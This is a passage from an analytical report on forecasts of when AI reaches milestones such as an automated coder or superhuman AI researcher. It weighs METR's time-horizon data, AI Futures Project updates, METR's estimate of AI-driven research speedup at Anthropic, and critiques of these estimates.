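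Whether the gap is growing matters more than its current size. A constant gap delays every forecast date by the same amount, but a growing one means that work inside companies is on a slower trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, while Redwood Research found a smaller gap and saw no sign that it was growing rapidly.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new task set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring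 philosophical arguments. A forecaster who chose "designs a useful experiment" as the milestone would get a later date than one who chose "writes a year's worth of code", even if both used METR's data.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, translates trends like these into dates for named milestones. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. Three of its milestones are:

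| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

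The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are both defined by what a company would choose. This avoids having to decide how much each skill counts, since the company would do that itself. But a company might prefer AI to its engineers while the engineers were still better at some parts of the job, much as a farm might give up its labourers before its tractors. AI could therefore reach either milestone without beating people at everything involved.

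The forecast dates for an automated coder moved earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported new medians in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised them in August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
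| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, which starts from 3.1 hours, the shorter doubling time cuts the wait for a three-year horizon from 60 months to 44, and lowering the required horizon to one year cuts it to 37. He kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his view of how it corresponded to METR's hours.

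That correspondence is so uncertain that the forecasters looked for alternatives. In August they wrote that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough for an automated coder. They also disagreed about whether doubling times would keep shrinking. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's estimates of an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, the wait is

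5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If an automated coder needed an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date would be only about four months later. The starting level matters much more. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, which came from a METR study that probably underestimated it. Starting there, the wait is 44 months. Uplift makes the line easier to place, but researchers then need to know how much AI is helping now, which they find difficult to measure.

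In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts again. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They used several methods:

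| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that employees report | Mid-2028 |
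| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the latest evidence | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most use data from one company over roughly one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

The group's record gives mixed support for such early dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Yet by November they thought AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

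### METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic

The largest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

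The team's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. The team calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A chart that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4.

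METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be, which is close to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9. Their own model had given at most a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. Using the all-developer figure of 0.4 instead of 0.9 gives about 1.3, which would be much less surprising.

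Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

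Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from more training computation and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would need a speedup of four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, since the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

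Karthik Tadepalli, who modelled the feedback from AI to AI research, initially accepted METR's finding but later objected, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), that METR ruled out only training computation. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, a model he uses suggests that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI.

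Tadepalli also thinks the reported speedups are far too high. By his calculation, a company whose researchers really worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 98% of them than give up the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues, which he converts to a speedup of about 1.3. But OpenAI asked about having its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true speedup from AI is probably above 1.3, as Tadepalli expects, but his calculation is a good reason to doubt the staff's figure of 12.

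### Placing people on a capability index

A forecaster can place people on the same scale as the models instead of choosing a number of hours. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with the method behind Epoch's capability index, treating groups of people as extra test-takers.

| Group | Capability | Date when the best models match it |
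|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (well educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The models' trend line rises by about 0.8 a year, which puts the dates for "AI matches an expert" and "AI matches the best" almost two and a half years apart. The 95% interval for the projected date runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. Their position is based on a leading player's score on the GeoBench test and the three-time Olympiad medallist's score on the MATH benchmark. AI models had passed the medallist's score by 2024, yet on this scale they aren't projected to match top performers until 2027.

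The order of the human groups also depends on which tests the lab includes. It removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly puzzles and common-sense questions that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because researchers had mostly given the easy tests to ordinary people and the hard ones to experts, and the formula gives heavy weight to success on tests where AI does poorly. A commenter objected that AI had clearly not overtaken average humans in every sense, since such people still had jobs. The lab replied that the dates apply only to technical questions with definite answers.

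In August 2026 the same lab rebuilt the scale with four abilities instead of one, and included the tests it had previously removed. It assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, because the data were too sparse to give a stable answer without assumptions like this.

| Ability | Best models in August 2026 | Later crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | None left |
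| Carrying out long tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Solving unfamiliar abstract puzzles | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Answering older types of test question | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models | No forecast |

A forecaster who cares about scientific knowledge would therefore say that AI has already surpassed people, while one who cares about abstract puzzles would expect that in 2028. But every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on the science scale, including models that could not have done a scientist's job. These tests mainly measure recall of facts from a whole field. On one four-option test, well-educated people from other fields got 22% right, below the 25% expected from guessing.

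The dates for the other abilities are unstable. The lab ran its calculation ten times, and four runs produced a different answer that fitted the scores equally well. In those runs, AI was about to pass every human group at long tasks but was still below the average human at abstract puzzles. Better tests of people would help more than further tests of AI, since researchers have only a handful of human results for long tasks.

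### What remains after the definitions match

Some disagreements about dates disappear once people name the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several things people may mean when they ask how much time is left, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it affects the physical world, and until people can no longer change what happens.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the expert panel of spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, even assuming it arrives this century. Different milestones can't explain this gap, because the two are about equally demanding. Both cover nearly all mental work and leave out physical work. TED-AI sets a higher human standard, but the panel also limits the cost to five times that of human labour and requires a commercial release and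 agreement among most panelists.

Most of the gap remains even after a generous allowance for the remaining differences. Suppose TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027 but costs 100 times as much as human labour. If its cost halves every year, it will take a little over four years to fall to a twentieth and meet the panel's limit. Two more years for a commercial release and for the panelists to agree would bring the date to 2034, 16 years before the panel's median.

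The AI Futures dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel's definition does not. Panelists who expect a long pause should give later dates, and sharing a definition would not change that expectation. METR's November study came out months after the panel answered, but it doesn't fully explain the gap, because in April Kokotajlo and Lifland already had medians of 2028 and 2030 for an automated coder.

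Forecasters also disagree widely when they use the same definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared well-known forecasters in April, using the rough definition that AI can do most mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Their dates were still far apart, although everyone who had changed a forecast since January had moved it earlier. FutureSearch acknowledges that the definition only loosely fit what some of them were forecasting. In August, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters used the same definition of an automated coder and the same model, but their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland's own forecast gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by October 2070.

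The AI Futures forecasters and people with later dates disagree partly about whether AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else. Lifland and colleagues treat this step as one more stage of the same process, so their dates for the two milestones are close together. Tadepalli points out that people with late dates usually dispute this step. They expect AI developers to lack data from other fields, where results may be slow to appear or hard to judge. METR studied progress at building AI, so its findings give someone who expects AI to stall in other fields no reason to change their mind.

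They also disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from AI's own work and how much from computing power. If AI's work is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly. If computing power is the main cause, progress will slow when companies can no longer buy chips so fast. Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind as evidence that computing power matters more. Its public models had been well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic but largely caught up in late 2026. That would be odd if the best internal models gave a company a decisive lead, though he allows that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

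Redwood Research and Naam disagree about how far success on tests carries over to ordinary work, even though both look at the same kind of work inside AI companies. More published data like OpenAI's and Google's could resolve this within a year or so, because internal horizons would soon differ greatly depending on whether the gap between performance on tests and on ordinary work stays constant or grows. Anthropic has released much less of this data, although its reported speedup is the main reason for the earliest forecast dates.

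People who accept most of the same evidence can still weigh it differently. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update and uses its definitions, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
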